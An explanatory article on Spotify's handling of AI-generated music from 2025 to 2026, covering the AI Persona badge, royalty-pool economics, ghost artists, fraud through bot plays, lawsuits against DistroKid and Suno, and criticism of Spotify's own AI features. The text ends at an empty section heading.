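# Spotify and the backlash over AI-generated music

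## How generated music reached Spotify, and what happened in August 2026

On 11 August 2026 Spotify, the Swedish company behind the world's largest music streaming service, announced that it would put an "AI Persona" badge on artist profiles whose public identity appears to be AI-generated and, by default, leave their music out of its recommendations. It promised the first badges for mid-September.

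The announcement came as programs such as Suno and Udio made songs easier to produce by turning a typed description into a finished recording. Carman (2026) wrote for Bloomberg, in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI*, that the technology lets musical novices create professional-sounding songs in seconds. The term "generated music" covers songs whose audio an AI model made entirely, but not songs by a band that used AI to clean up an old tape or try out a harmony. The badge describes the person on the profile, not how the songs were made. Spotify's help page *AI Persona Badging* defines an AI Persona as an artist with an AI-made, photorealistic, human-like identity, so a profile full of generated songs under a cartoon or a picture of a sunset falls outside the definition.

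Commentators mostly welcomed the badge but blamed Spotify for making it necessary. *Spotify's AI debacle is a mess of its own making*, Daniel John's column for the design magazine Creative Bloq, supplied the phrase that caught on. The dispute goes back at least to the summer of 2025, when an invented band drew millions of plays. By December 2026, part of it had moved into the courts, where record companies are suing the firms that make and deliver generated songs.

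### From a prompt to a payment

A user of Suno or Udio describes a style and mood, supplies lyrics or has the model write them, and receives a complete recording with vocals and instruments. Users who dislike the result can generate another. Both companies put an inaudible watermark in the audio, according to 404 Media's *Spotify's AI Problem Is So Bad Random People Are Stepping In*, and in theory a streaming service could use it to recognise the file later. Houghton (2026) explains in *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music* that Suno can't track a song after the user exports it. Finding out where the songs go therefore requires information from the next company in the chain.

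That company is a distributor. Spotify takes recordings from labels and distributors, not directly from the public, so a musician without a label pays a firm such as DistroKid or TuneCore to deliver the files to streaming services and collect the royalties. The uploader picks the artist name, the titles and the cover picture. DistroKid charges a flat fee, however much a customer uploads. *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit* (Boles, 2026), on the small music-news site Lockgroove, reports that the company has used this as a defence in court, arguing that it has no reason to welcome bad actors because another upload earns it nothing. That is true, but a flat fee also makes the thousandth song free to upload, which benefits somebody with a song generator much more than a band that releases one album every two years.

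Most generated music seems to be made with Suno and distributed through DistroKid. Boles reports that the Streaming Integrity Initiative examined 1,551 AI-made tracks submitted to its charts in the first quarter of 2026 and found that 90.4% were made with Suno and 75.8% were distributed through DistroKid. Houghton cites an analysis of 1,743 tracks by 886 artists in 54 countries, in which 92.8% of the tracks came from Suno and 77.6% of the releases with an identifiable distributor came through DistroKid. The results are so similar that the two samples may share many tracks. At least the first sample is also biased, because people who hide their use of AI don't enter songs in a chart for AI music. Still, DistroKid says it delivers about 40% of all new music worldwide, so its share of the generated songs in these samples is nearly double its share of new music overall.

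The volume of uploads makes checking hard. According to court filings that Houghton describes, DistroKid delivered nearly 12 million tracks to one major streaming service in six months, more than half of everything that service received. That is about 65,000 tracks a day, including both human-made and generated music. DistroKid runs AI-detection software on uploads but has not made public how many tracks the software has flagged.

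After delivery, the song appears in Spotify's catalogue under an artist profile, which may not belong to the uploader. Spotify's September 2025 AI policy described uploaders who fraudulently deliver music, generated or otherwise, to another artist's page. 404 Media had reported a case that year in which a scammer published generated songs under the name of a dead musician. Living musicians then wrote in to say the same had happened to them.

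A song doesn't gain listeners just by being in the catalogue. A few people may search for it or follow the artist. Other users may add it to their playlists, some of which have larger audiences than a radio station. Spotify itself may also recommend the song, either through personalised features such as Discover Weekly, a playlist its software compiles for each listener, or through its editors' playlists. Under the August announcement, Spotify will not recommend AI Personas in either way, except to listeners who already follow them. Some uploaders instead commit fraud through artificial streaming, in which bots or paid accounts play the song, so it needs no human audience.

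Then comes the money. Spotify has no fixed price for a play. Every month it sets aside part of what subscribers and advertisers pay and divides that sum, the royalty pool, according to each recording's share of all plays. With a pool of R dollars and N plays in total, a recording with n plays brings in

R × n / N

dollars, which go to the label or distributor and from there to the musician. Suppose, with round numbers that are not Spotify's own, that the pool holds $100 million and listeners make 25 billion plays. A play is then worth 0.4 cents, and a song with 50,000 plays earns $200. Now let a fraudster add 250 million bot plays, one per cent of the total. The pool stays as it was, because bots bring in no new subscribers worth speaking of. The fraudster collects about $990,000, and the song with 50,000 plays earns $198.

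The musician would never notice losing two dollars, but every other rights holder also loses one per cent, and the fraudster can take that share without having a hit. In September 2025, Spotify warned that mass uploads and other spam tactics can dilute the pool. It said people were drawn to these tactics by the growth in its yearly music payouts, from $1 billion in 2014 to $10 billion in 2024.

Spotify counts a play only if someone listens for at least 30 seconds. Since early 2024, a recording has also needed at least 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months to earn any recording royalties. The money that recordings below that threshold would have earned stays in the pool for the others.

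Both rules affect what a cheat will upload. A play of 31 seconds pays as much as one of six minutes, so very short tracks are attractive. Playing 31-second tracks on a loop yields about 116 plays an hour, compared with 20 for three-minute songs. The threshold penalizes cheats who spread their plays thinly to avoid notice. Ten thousand tracks with 900 plays each earn nothing, but the same nine million plays spread over 9,000 tracks, 1,000 each, would earn $36,000 at the rate in the example. Tracks with few plays therefore earn nothing, whether they were generated or made by people, but a generated song can still earn money if it reaches the threshold through real or bought plays.

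Spotify said in 2025 that it treats all music equally, whatever tools its makers used, and the badge has not changed the payments. Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*, notes that generated tracks still earn standard royalties on legitimate plays.

### From the Velvet Sundown to the volunteer trackers

In 2023, Spotify and other services took down a track that used cloned voices of Drake and the Weeknd, after Universal Music Group, the largest record company, invoked its copyright. In 2024, hundreds of artists, including Billie Eilish and Stevie Wonder, signed an open letter against uses of AI that infringe or devalue human artists' work. The next case did not involve the cloned voice of an artist with lawyers.

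In the summer of 2025, a band called the Velvet Sundown released two albums of psychedelic rock. Its pictures showed four men with shaggy hair. Michigan Public's *AI-generated music is here to stay*, an NPR report from August 2025, gives the fullest account. The songs appeared in listeners' Discover Weekly playlists and on third-party playlists with hundreds of thousands of followers, and within a few weeks they had millions of plays. A man who said he belonged to the band then talked to journalists, including Rolling Stone's, about its use of AI. He later admitted that he had no connection to the band and had wanted to troll the press. Finally, the band's Spotify biography changed to describe a "synthetic music project" whose music was composed and voiced by AI.

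The Velvet Sundown did not imitate an existing artist, so it broke none of Spotify's rules and its profile stayed up. Its third album had come out on 14 July. Listeners had assumed that the four men in the band's photograph were real, though nobody had promised them that. Spotify's own software also recommended the band to people who didn't know it. Nobody outside the company can say how many of the plays came from Discover Weekly, from other people's playlists or from the news coverage. Manuel Moussallam, head of research at the French streaming service Deezer, told NPR that interest in acts like this spikes with media attention and soon drops.

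Deezer had begun to detect and tag AI-generated songs that June, and YouTube, Meta and TikTok were labelling AI content in some form. Spotify was not, and when NPR asked whether it might, a spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny it, saying the company "doesn't police the tools artists use in their creative process". The spokesperson said Spotify's rules dealt with deception, impersonation and spam. Liz Pelly, a journalist who has written a book on Spotify, said in NPR's report that listeners could not make informed choices without accurate labels, and that this had been a problem on streaming services for nearly a decade.

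A month later, in September 2025, Spotify published its first policy on AI. It banned voice clones that the imitated artist had not authorised, announced a filter against spam tracks, and backed an industry standard for musicians to disclose in a song's credits where they had used AI. These disclosures, called AI Credits, are voluntary and reach Spotify through the distributor. Spotify conceded that they were not "a complete solution", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to show AI tags in Song Credits*, and said it had not wanted to wait for the whole industry to agree.

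In March 2026 Spotify began testing a tool that lets artists approve releases before they appear on their profiles. On 30 April it introduced Verified by Spotify, a badge for profiles that it has reviewed and judged to represent a real artist. The Star's *Spotify rolls out badge to distinguish human artists from AI* (2026) described growing alarm in the industry at the time of the launch. Deezer had just reported that generated tracks made up 44% of its daily uploads, and Sony Music said it had sought the removal of more than 135,000 AI songs that mimicked its artists on streaming services. The badge caused some confusion. CBS News' *Spotify's new badge identifies human artists, as AI music floods in* introduced it as a tool that shows whether a person or an AI created a song, but the badge verifies only the artist and doesn't show how a song was made.

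By July some people were trying to label AI-generated music themselves rather than wait for Spotify to do it. 404 Media described two websites built for this, SoullessMusic and SlopTracker. Graeme Fulton built SoullessMusic after he could no longer tell which music was AI-generated and saw musicians on Instagram complain that strangers had copied their songs or their looks. His detector combines open-source models with a search of each track's metadata for traces of a generator. Users submit tracks they suspect, and Fulton reviews them by hand before adding them to the database. He admits that he sometimes gets it wrong. SlopTracker lets a visitor paste in a link to a Spotify track and estimates the probability that it is AI-generated.

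One of their cases was Slime Dot, supposedly a young R&B singer from Las Vegas, with more than 100,000 monthly listeners. In May, GQ magazine had published an interview in which she denied being an AI artist, and had presented it as debunking the rumours. GQ later added a note conceding that Slime Dot was an AI avatar. SlopTracker rated one of her songs 95% likely to have been made with Suno. A second profile, Qajar Jazz, published hours of "Iranian jazz" every week and had almost 30,000 monthly listeners on Spotify. Its YouTube videos carried a fine-print notice that they were AI-generated, but there was no such notice on Spotify.

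SoullessMusic also estimates from public play counts that the artists in its database earn a total of $5.7 million a year, with $1.5 million going to a single act, mikeeysmind. That total is about 0.06% of the $10 billion that Spotify paid out in 2024. The estimate covers only artists whom a volunteer has found and relies on a detector with known errors, so it is a poor guide to the total earnings of generated music on Spotify. It does show that a generated act could make a good living there before the badge was introduced.

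404 Media's reporter looked at dozens of such tracks that month and saw the promised AI Credits on none of them. In *Is Spotify Guarding Against One Type of AI Market Distortion*, a column on the music-business site Hypebot, Kołodziej (2026) asked whether the company was making money from one kind of AI distortion while guarding against another. The singer Lorde criticised Spotify's AI-written song summaries on social media and asked that artists be able to opt out.

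### The reaction in August

Spotify said it created its 11 August badge because listeners had told it they disliked discovering that a profile that seemed human was AI. Artists could declare themselves as AI from that day. Spotify said it would review the profiles of artists who did not, notify those it planned to mark, and hear appeals.

Most news reports repeated this without comment. Dawn's *Spotify to add 'AI Persona' badges to AI-generated artist profiles* (2026) and Bloomberg's story are both neutral in tone. Some headlines and summaries were less restrained. Euronews' *Spotify moves to expose the AI-generated artists flooding its platform* (2026) presented the flood as fact without arguing for it. Washenko's *Spotify AI Persona labels will alert listeners if an artist isn't real* (2026), in Engadget, did the same with a summary line about an "onslaught" of generated music.

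John's column in Creative Bloq went furthest. He welcomed Spotify's wish to act, but read the announcement as a big technology company admitting that something had gone wrong. He wrote that users hadn't asked for an endless supply of synthetic artists, and that real artists hadn't asked to compete with them. He argued that the platforms had let this happen because they reward quantity and novelty, and that they now had to clean it up. In his view, streaming and AI each offer infinite content, and combining them could only produce infinite slop, meaning mass-produced synthetic filler that nobody wanted.

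John's piece is short and imprecise in places. He writes that Spotify is moving generated music to a separate part of the service, but the badge depends on the persona shown on the profile, not on whether the music is generated. He also presents the removal of 75 million spam tracks as recent news, although Spotify had given that figure in September 2025. *Spotify to start labelling "AI personas"* (2026), from the trade publication Complete Music Update, makes a similar mistake about the badge, describing the personas as non-existent artists with profiles full of generated music, as many of them surely are. John's central charge concerns what Spotify rewarded and when it could have acted, and does not depend on either detail he got wrong.

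Chris DeVille, writing in Stereogum's *Spotify Announces Badge For "AI Personas," Will Exclude Their Music From Recommendations* (2026), called the badge "a good step" and thought the new policy would, in theory, stop Spotify from pushing synthetic music of its own. He wrote that musicians naturally feared this as generated songs poured in. The worry goes back to Pelly's reporting that Spotify fills playlists with background music by "ghost artists", which it licenses at a lower royalty rate. The musician Damon Krukowski has pointed out that companies with ties to Spotify own some of this music, and named the catalogue of Johan Röhr, a composer who has released music under more than 650 names.

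Spotify disputes this. In 2025 it told NPR that such mood music is a very small part of what it offers and that rights holders license it like any other music, and in its September policy it said that it neither creates nor owns music. Still, the suspicion helps explain why Spotify got so little credit for a measure that gave critics much of what they had asked for. People who already believed that the company preferred cheap music saw little reason to trust what it said about AI.

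In *Spotify adds AI labels on suspected artists*, the Australian technology site Pickr called the badge "definitely a start" but raised a different objection. Paul McCartney and Randy Travis have both used AI on recordings, yet neither would get the badge because both are real people. The site saw a possible inequality in that. Whether it is one depends on what the label is for. The badge shows listeners whether the singer exists, but to find out whether a machine made the sound, they have to rely on someone having filled in the AI Credits.

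### Lawsuits, takedowns and the October update

The badge was due in mid-September. On 15 September, Universal sued DistroKid in Delaware. According to Houghton (2026), in *UMG Sues DistroKid For Alleged AI 'Slop' and Copyright Theft*, Universal accuses DistroKid of deceptive trade practices and of flooding streaming platforms with undisclosed generated music. Universal also says that DistroKid kept distributing sped-up and slowed-down copies of its recordings without permission. It lists 1,000 recordings, for which statutory damages could reach $150 million. Universal insists that the suit "is not about" clearly labelled AI music. On 18 September, news emerged of a new suit against Suno. Universal and Sony argue that the company found a roundabout way to train its latest models on unlicensed music, according to Campbell (2026), in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates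 their copyright*.

*DistroKid Extends Reply Deadline, Pulls Tracks Amid UMG Suit* (Smith, 2026) reported on 12 October that DistroKid had begun pulling tracks from streaming services. According to Hypebot, some of them belonged to human musicians, who then waited on slow customer support to get their songs back. This is an early sign that stricter checking can harm human musicians, though nobody has published a count of the tracks wrongly removed.

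In mid-October Universal and Sony filed a motion in federal court in Manhattan to make DistroKid hand over monthly totals of how many tracks its software analysed, how many it flagged as AI-generated, and what royalties those tracks earned. The labels want the figures for their case against Suno, which defends its training on copyrighted recordings as fair use, an exception in American copyright law. Houghton explains that the labels must show that generated audio harms the market for human work to defeat that defence. DistroKid replied that it is a third party to that dispute and will cooperate with the legal process. The motion may matter more for the public argument than either lawsuit, because if the court grants it and the figures become public, they would replace much of the guesswork about how much generated music reaches the services and what it earns there.

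Spotify reported on its own efforts on 20 October. By then it had put the AI Persona badge on thousands of profiles, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million "Spammy Tracks"* (2026), and had removed more than 50 million slop and spam tracks from recommendations. McNeal's *Spotify's war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* (2026) adds that Spotify had changed its recommendation system several times in six months to recommend more music by human artists, and that it planned to open the profile-approval tool to all artists by the end of the year.

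Many of the songs are still in Spotify's catalogue, although the word "Removes" in the headline of River (2026), *Spotify Removes Over 50 Million AI 'Slop and Spam' Tracks*, implies that they are gone. *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem* (Holt, 2026) complained that many tracks remained, and noted that Spotify had not necessarily wiped them entirely. Critics had asked in August why the company took so long to label anything, and by October Engadget was asking why so much of the material was still there.

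Neither Spotify nor its critics took a comparable step in November, but the argument over DistroKid's detection records continued. On 4 December DistroKid asked the Delaware court to dismiss Universal's suit. It says that Universal can point to only five instances, out of tens of millions of recordings, in which DistroKid went on distributing tracks that the streaming services had not flagged, and that Universal sued to weaken a rival. DistroKid also argues that Universal, with about 35% of the recorded-music market, gains more from inflated plays than any distributor does. This is doubtful, because fake plays of tracks that aren't Universal's reduce its share of the royalty pool without changing the pool's size. Universal would gain only if the fake plays were of its own recordings. Universal's reply is due on 15 January 2027.

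### How large the backlash was

The recorded complaints about AI-generated music on Spotify come mostly from journalists who write about music and technology, along with record companies, a few well-known musicians and the volunteers behind two websites. "Backlash" is a strong word for this if it suggests a crowd. The complaints built up over more than a year, and in August 2026 the critics got a specific event to respond to and a phrase to use.

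The musicians' part in the backlash is easy to overstate. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists*, another NPR report, names SZA and Lorde as two of the most outspoken critics. But SZA's comment that she feels "at war" with AI was about the technology in general, and Lorde objected to the song summaries. The 2024 open letter came before the Velvet Sundown. The musicians with the most direct grievance found generated songs on their own profiles or copies of their work under other names. Most of them are unknown, and their complaints are recorded in social-media posts and letters to reporters. The record companies have pursued Suno and DistroKid in these cases, but not Spotify, which pays them.

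There is even less evidence about ordinary listeners. Spotify says they were "clear" in disliking human-looking AI profiles but has not said how many complained or how it asked them. In a reader poll in McNeal's article, 25% of 374 votes went to "not happy with AI additions and lack of discovery" and another 26% to refusing streaming services altogether. The voters were self-selected readers of an Android news site, and the first answer combined AI with a separate complaint about discovery. Neither John's column nor the Bloomberg and NPR reports give a number for cancelled subscriptions, petition signatures or artists who withdrew their music over the issue. Such protests may well have taken place, but their size and any influence on Spotify's decision remain undocumented.

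## The case that Spotify brought the problem on itself

John, who called the situation a mess of Spotify's own making, wrote mainly about incentives. Other critics have added that Spotify had already filled playlists with anonymous music, put off labelling AI-generated music, recommended it to people who hadn't looked for it, and sells AI products itself. Much of this is documented. The case is weaker on Spotify's motives and on what would have happened if it had acted sooner.

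### Why streaming attracts cheap songs

John writes that platforms reward quantity and novelty, but he doesn't explain how. Most of the explanation is the royalty formula, under which a play earns the same whether the recording cost $5,000 or five cents. At 0.4 cents a play, a band that spent $5,000 in a studio needs 1.25 million plays to get its money back. Someone who generates 1,000 songs for the price of a monthly subscription collects $6,000 if each song gets 1,500 plays, so none of the songs has to be popular.

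Spotify answers that it removes such material. In July 2026 Sam Duboff, a Spotify executive, described a "big team" that looks for new tricks spammers might try, and conceded that not every generated track is slop. TechSpot, which reported his remarks, also wrote that bots upload around 100,000 songs to Spotify every day. That is very unlikely, because DistroKid's 65,000 tracks a day made up more than half of what one major service received, which puts the total there below 130,000. The 100,000 is probably the total for all uploads to Spotify, by people and bots.

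The incentive is real, but it isn't unique to Spotify. Deezer tags generated songs and keeps them out of its recommendations, yet their share of its daily uploads rose from about 20% in August 2025, when Michigan Public carried NPR's report, to 44% the following April. A defender of Spotify could conclude that its policies had little effect on how many generated songs were uploaded. Critics can reply that a distributor can send the same file to many services at once, so songs uploaded to earn money on Spotify would appear on Deezer too. Distributors share the blame either way. An NPR report from October 2025, published by Michigan Public (2025), found that they often pass songs on without any authentication.

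Kieran Press-Reynolds, a columnist for the music magazine Pitchfork, accused Spotify of refusing to prohibit AI-generated music "simply because it's generating streams" (quoted by Tangermann in the technology site Futurism's *AI Slop Now Invading Spotify's Discover Weekly Lists*). Rowan Davies disagrees in TechRadar's *Some Spotify users are convinced the platform is creating AI artist profiles*, and is right that a generated song on standard terms earns Spotify no more than a human one. Spotify paid about 70% of its 2025 revenue to rights holders, and play counts determine only how they split that money. Spotify would profit if it could get generated music for less, or if generated songs kept people subscribed for longer, though nobody has offered evidence that they do.

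### Ghost artists and Johan Röhr

Since 2016, critics have accused Spotify of seeking out cheaper music. That year the trade site Music Business Worldwide reported that Spotify was obtaining instrumentals in bulk from production companies at a reduced royalty rate and promoting them on its relaxation playlists. The artists credited on these tracks often had millions of plays but no trace outside Spotify. Liz Pelly calls them "ghost artists". Real musicians, not AI, wrote and played the music, but the credited names and biographies were invented.

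Pelly (2025), in *"Mood Machine" probes the mysteries of the Spotify playlist*, an extract from her book, describes Ekfat, whose Spotify biography presented him as a classically trained Icelandic beatmaker who until 2019 had released music only on limited-edition cassettes. Linus Larsson, an editor at the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter, told her that Ekfat was really three Swedish men. One Ekfat track has more than four million plays, and Spotify's editors put Ekfat's music on playlists such as Lofi House. In 2022 Dagens Nyheter compared streaming data with documents from STIM, the Swedish copyright organisation, and found that about 20 songwriters were behind more than 500 artist names.

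Ekfat's label was usually Firefly Entertainment, a company in Karlstad whose revenue had grown tenfold in a few years. Pelly found that Firefly's founder, Fredrik Hult, was an old friend of Nick Holmstén, who became Spotify's global head of music. They had played in the same band in the late 1990s. Larsson told her it was no coincidence that Firefly had so many places on popular playlists. The friendship is well documented, but it doesn't prove that Holmstén did the company favours.

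Pelly described Spotify's wider arrangement for such music in an interview with the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED. The company's research in 2012 had identified "lean back" listeners, people who pick a mood and let the music run without caring who plays it. Spotify then bought a company that made playlists for moods and activities. By 2017 it had a programme called Perfect Fit Content, under which stock-music companies accepted lower royalties and Spotify gave their tracks priority on those playlists. Senior staff encouraged editors to add the tracks. Many editors disliked this, and Spotify eventually hired a new team to handle the programme. The musicians got a fee up front but rarely a share of the royalties, even when a track did extremely well.

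KQED's host, relaying Pelly's findings, said that by 2023 such tracks made up more than 90% of hundreds of playlists. In Harper's Magazine, Pelly wrote more cautiously that the team in charge of the programme was monitoring several hundred playlists. Some of those may have had a smaller share of such tracks.

Spotify has a clear financial motive. The Fader's *Spotify is populating its playlists with "ghost artists"* (2024) reports Pelly's allegation that the lower rates lift Spotify's profit margins. Spotify hasn't published the size of the discount, but if it were 25%, a play that normally costs 0.4 cents would cost 0.3, and Spotify would save $1 million on every billion plays that moved to the cheaper tracks.

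Anonymous music can reach a very large audience on Spotify. In March 2024 Dagens Nyheter reported that the composer Johan Röhr had released more than 2,700 songs under at least 656 artist names, among them Adelmar Borrego and Mingmei Hsueh. According to the newspaper's figures, which Music Business Worldwide's *This 'secret' composer is behind 650 fake artists on Spotify* sets out, the songs had been played about 15 billion times. That made Röhr one of the 100 most-streamed artists in Spotify's history, ahead of Michael Jackson and Metallica. His company took in the equivalent of $3.1 million in 2022, all from royalties, though he had also written well-known Swedish songs under his own name.

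Spotify's editors had a large part in this. Röhr's music was on at least 144 official playlists, whose songs Spotify chooses. On Stress Relief, which had 1.45 million followers, he had made 41 of the 270 songs. His label, Overtone Studios, belongs to the production-music company Epidemic Sound. Overtone's chief executive called him a pioneer of mood music and said that many of the names were old and inactive.

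Spotify has never denied using this kind of music. Julia Levander, its Nordic head of communications, told Dagens Nyheter that the music is mainly in the app's Focus section, which limits its competition with artists in traditional genres. She added that Spotify doesn't stop musicians from using pseudonyms and that demand for the music is growing.

Complete Music Update's *Mood music maker scores fifteen billion streams* (2024) offers a better defence than Spotify's own. Prince released music under half a dozen names without being accused of fraud. Röhr saw that hugely popular playlists needed a kind of music few labels were supplying, and he made it. If his label accepted a lower rate in return for more placements, the deal resembles a record company giving a shop a discount to stock its CDs by the door. Others compare such deals to payola, the secret payments that record companies once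 made to radio stations. Knowing the terms would help to decide which comparison is fairer, but Spotify declined to discuss its deal with Overtone.

The invented names and the playlist placements are therefore well established. Pelly's account of the lower rates draws on former employees and internal messages, and Spotify's statement to NPR that "the terms of each agreement vary" doesn't contradict it. The link between ghost artists and generated music is harder to document. Critics suggest that Spotify spent years getting people used to anonymous music, so few of them noticed when songs had no human artist at all. Pelly's observation that fans of lo-fi hip-hop came to follow playlists more than artists supports this. But she also says that commercial radio encouraged similar listening long before Spotify, and nobody has measured whether people who use mood playlists accept generated songs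 more readily.

Clearly, though, a generated track would not stand out on such a playlist. For *Ghost Artists and the Rise of Perfect Fit Content on Streaming*, the music-data company Chartmetric examined a playlist called Peaceful Retreat and could trace only five of its 100 artists to real people who took credit for the music. The others may be human composers under pseudonyms, generated projects or a mixture. The critic Ted Gioia went further in The Honest Broker's *The Rise of the Anonymous Music Star*, asking whether streaming platforms see famous artists as a threat to their brands. Röhr's success fits that theory, but we would also expect it if Spotify simply wanted cheap music that people didn't skip.

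### More than a year without a label

Spotify scheduled its badges for fifteen months after Deezer's first tags. In the meantime it relied on voluntary disclosure, and 404 Media used the case of Slime Dot to show how that worked in practice.

Slime Dot, the invented singer whom GQ presented as real, had posted a picture of herself with Drake on Instagram. She brushed off the magazine's question about AI by saying that "the truth doesn't matter these days". SoullessMusic, a database run by volunteers, rated her "almost certainly AI" based on an analysis of three tracks and the number of songs she had released in a short time. In its later correction, GQ still insisted that the talent behind the music was undeniable.

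According to 404 Media, Spotify could have prevented the confusion by flagging her music, as YouTube does. That would have worked only if Spotify applied the label itself, since someone prepared to deceive a magazine would hardly have labeled the music voluntarily. GQ could also have run the songs through a public detector before publishing the interview.

The comparison with YouTube is weaker than it looks. It's unclear whether YouTube or the channel added the fine-print notice to the Qajar Jazz videos, and many commenters still thought the musicians were human. A label that few people see would have done little to inform Slime Dot's listeners either.

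TechRadar's *Spotify denies it's pushing unwanted AI slop onto subscribers* reports Spotify's reply in January 2026, which was that it supports disclosure in the credits but "it's not always possible to draw a simple line" between AI and non-AI music. Drawing that line is hard for a song with a human singer and a generated backing track, but much easier for a photorealistic singer who doesn't exist. In August Spotify itself wrote that it can "help make a clear determination" about whether a profile represents an actual human. That reasoning would have applied equally well to the Velvet Sundown's four shaggy-haired men a year earlier, since it doesn't depend on anything discovered in 2026.

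Spotify can point out that musicians were using the voluntary system, submitting tens of thousands of AI Credits a day by August. 404 Media found none on dozens of suspected AI tracks. The two findings needn't conflict, since a voluntary system gets disclosures from people with nothing to hide, not from people running a fake singer.

Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, did not hold Spotify solely responsible for labelling AI music. He told NPR that a grocery shop doesn't write the nutrition labels on the food it sells, and that ideally uploaders should disclose their use of AI. But he said platforms have little reason to enforce such disclosure, because more content brings in more advertising money. That would make Spotify's delay predictable, though not necessarily excusable. Farid thought it might take government regulation to change platforms'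 incentives.

### Recommendations that listeners had not asked for

Spotify recommends songs as well as hosting them, which makes it harder for the company to plead ignorance about unlabelled AI music. Discover Weekly gives each listener 30 songs every Monday, Smart Shuffle mixes recommended songs with the listener's own, and autoplay keeps playing music when a playlist ends.

Complaints about generated songs in Discover Weekly go back to at least August 2024, when a user posted about them on Spotify's own forum. Tangermann collected later complaints from subscribers. One counted six generated songs among the week's 30, another found four among the first five, and several threatened to cancel. Tangermann also found generated impersonations in the playlists that show listeners new releases by artists they know. A fake placed on a real musician's page can therefore reach that musician's fans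 even if they don't search for it.

A user of the forum Hacker News said he had seen no generated music on Spotify until a friend sent him a song the friend had made with AI. After he played it, the recommendations in his usual genres were suddenly all AI. This is one man's account, but it fits what Pelly told KQED about how the recommendations work. The software can't measure what people like, so it predicts from their past plays which tracks they will start or at least won't skip. Playing a song out of curiosity or politeness may count much the same as playing it out of enthusiasm, and bland music that nobody bothers to skip does well.

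In the ugliest case, Spotify's autoplay followed a man's playlist of 1950s holiday songs with a generated track in the style of an old crooner, which turned "White Christmas" into a song about a whites-only Christmas. According to Headphonesty's *Spotify's Algorithm Keeps Recommending AI Songs With Hateful Lyrics, Users Report* (2026), Spotify removed the song after his post about it spread. The account behind it stayed up, with other inflammatory titles and around 26,000 monthly listeners. Autoplay may have chosen the track for its style, since software that matches songs by sound or audience doesn't necessarily check the lyrics.

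Spotify told TechRadar in January that it "does not promote or penalize tracks created using AI tools". This addressed the suspicion that it favoured generated music, but didn't help people who simply didn't want to hear any. Spotify was in effect confirming that it had no general filter against generated tracks, so its software would recommend them whenever they performed well. By August it was instead saying that it tunes its algorithms to "highlight authentic human artists" and tries to keep out spam, slop and low-effort content.

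That change is the best evidence that the complaints had some substance. The posts can't show how common the problem was, because people who got an ordinary Discover Weekly had no reason to write about it. Davies, who covers music streaming for TechRadar, says he has never run into generated music there himself. The complainers also judged by ear, or by clues such as empty biographies and AI-looking cover art, so they could have mistaken a human musician with a cheap cover for AI. The later removal of 50 million tracks from recommendations doesn't settle the matter either. Those tracks had been eligible until then, but many of them may never have reached anyone.

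### The AI products Spotify sells

Spotify was adding AI to its own app while promising to protect musicians from AI. At its 2026 investor day it announced Personal Podcasts, which turns a subscriber's typed request, such as one for a daily briefing on local news and concerts, into an episode spoken in a synthetic voice. Spotify's *Create, Control, and Personalize Your Listening Across Every Moment* said that paying users in the United States would get a set number of credits each month and could buy more. The company also announced Studio by Spotify Labs, a desktop program that can read a user's calendar and inbox to produce audio for the day ahead. Some of the technology press disliked these additions, as the title of Engadget's *Spotify is adding more AI gunk for podcasts and audiobooks* shows.

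Personal Podcasts are a poor example of Spotify causing the flood of generated music. The episodes are speech, and Spotify saves them in the private library of the person who asked for them, so they don't enter the public catalogue or appear in anyone else's recommendations. Spotify also says the episodes will link listeners to shows by human podcasters. They may take up time that people would otherwise spend on those shows or on music, but Spotify has published nothing that would show whether they do. Critics can fairly say that a company selling synthetic audio by the credit has less standing to present itself as the defender of human artists.

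The song summaries affect musicians more directly. They are part of About the Song, a feature Spotify launched in February 2026 to "explore the meaning behind the music", according to Far Out's *Lorde slams new AI-generated Spotify feature*. TechRadar reports that the feature uses AI to generate summaries of individual songs from third-party articles.

In July Lorde posted the summary of her song "Current Affairs" on Instagram. It said that on tour she stripped to her underwear during the song while a dancer poured water over her stomach, but she did that during a different song, "GRWM". She objected to the error, and also to attaching any AI-generated meaning to a song "right at the source", because it seemed to limit free interpretation.

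Spotify took the text down. The summary had attributed the mistake to an Australian concert review, and the reports don't settle whether the reviewer or the software mixed up the songs. MusicRadar's *Hey Spotify, I'm going to go out on a limb* quotes a spokesperson saying that the feature is in beta, presents cited information from third parties and will improve with feedback. That response addresses the mistake, but not Lorde's request for an opt-out or her point that even an accurate summary would be unwelcome. Her complaint wasn't about generated music, but it concerned a decision that was entirely Spotify's, which isn't true of most of what reaches the service through distributors.

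### The rumour that Spotify makes AI artists itself

Some listeners believe that Spotify itself creates fake singers. In 2026 a Reddit user pointed to the profile of an artist called Selah Stone and accused Spotify of "creating fake bios and pictures" to disguise her and others like her. Davies agrees that Stone is obviously AI-generated but called the accusation a conspiracy theory, because the person behind an artist, not Spotify, supplies the music and the profile.

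That is enough to explain Selah Stone, but it doesn't fully rule out the wider suspicion. Spotify could in principle order generated songs from a supplier, which would then deliver them in the usual way. The ghost-artist deals worked roughly like that, with human musicians. In an older version of the rumour, a listener named Faze noticed several versions of the same song on Spotify and concluded that the company "might be trying to shift listening time" from the major labels to cheaper generative music. *Is Spotify buying AI-generated imitation songs to avoid paying royalties?*, a fact-check by Singapore's Black Dot Research, traced the claims about fake artists to a 2016 Music Business Worldwide story about human producers.

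Spotify has denied the charge more than once. BetaNews' *Spotify denies creating and promoting 'fake artists' but the evidence is mounting* (2017) covered the first denial, and in January 2026 Spotify told TechRadar that it "does not create or own any music". Suspicious listeners have noticed that such denials are narrow. A company can truthfully say that it owns no music while paying other firms a reduced rate to provide it, and Pelly's reporting suggests that Spotify did this for years.

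Still, a past arrangement with human composers isn't evidence of a present one with Suno. Pelly drew on former employees and internal messages, and Dagens Nyheter on copyright records, to expose music that people had written and played. No comparable document or witness supports the claim that Spotify makes AI artists. The only evidence is odd-looking profiles and duplicated songs, which any outsider with a song generator and a DistroKid account could have created.

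## Spotify's case for acting against spam and deception, not against AI

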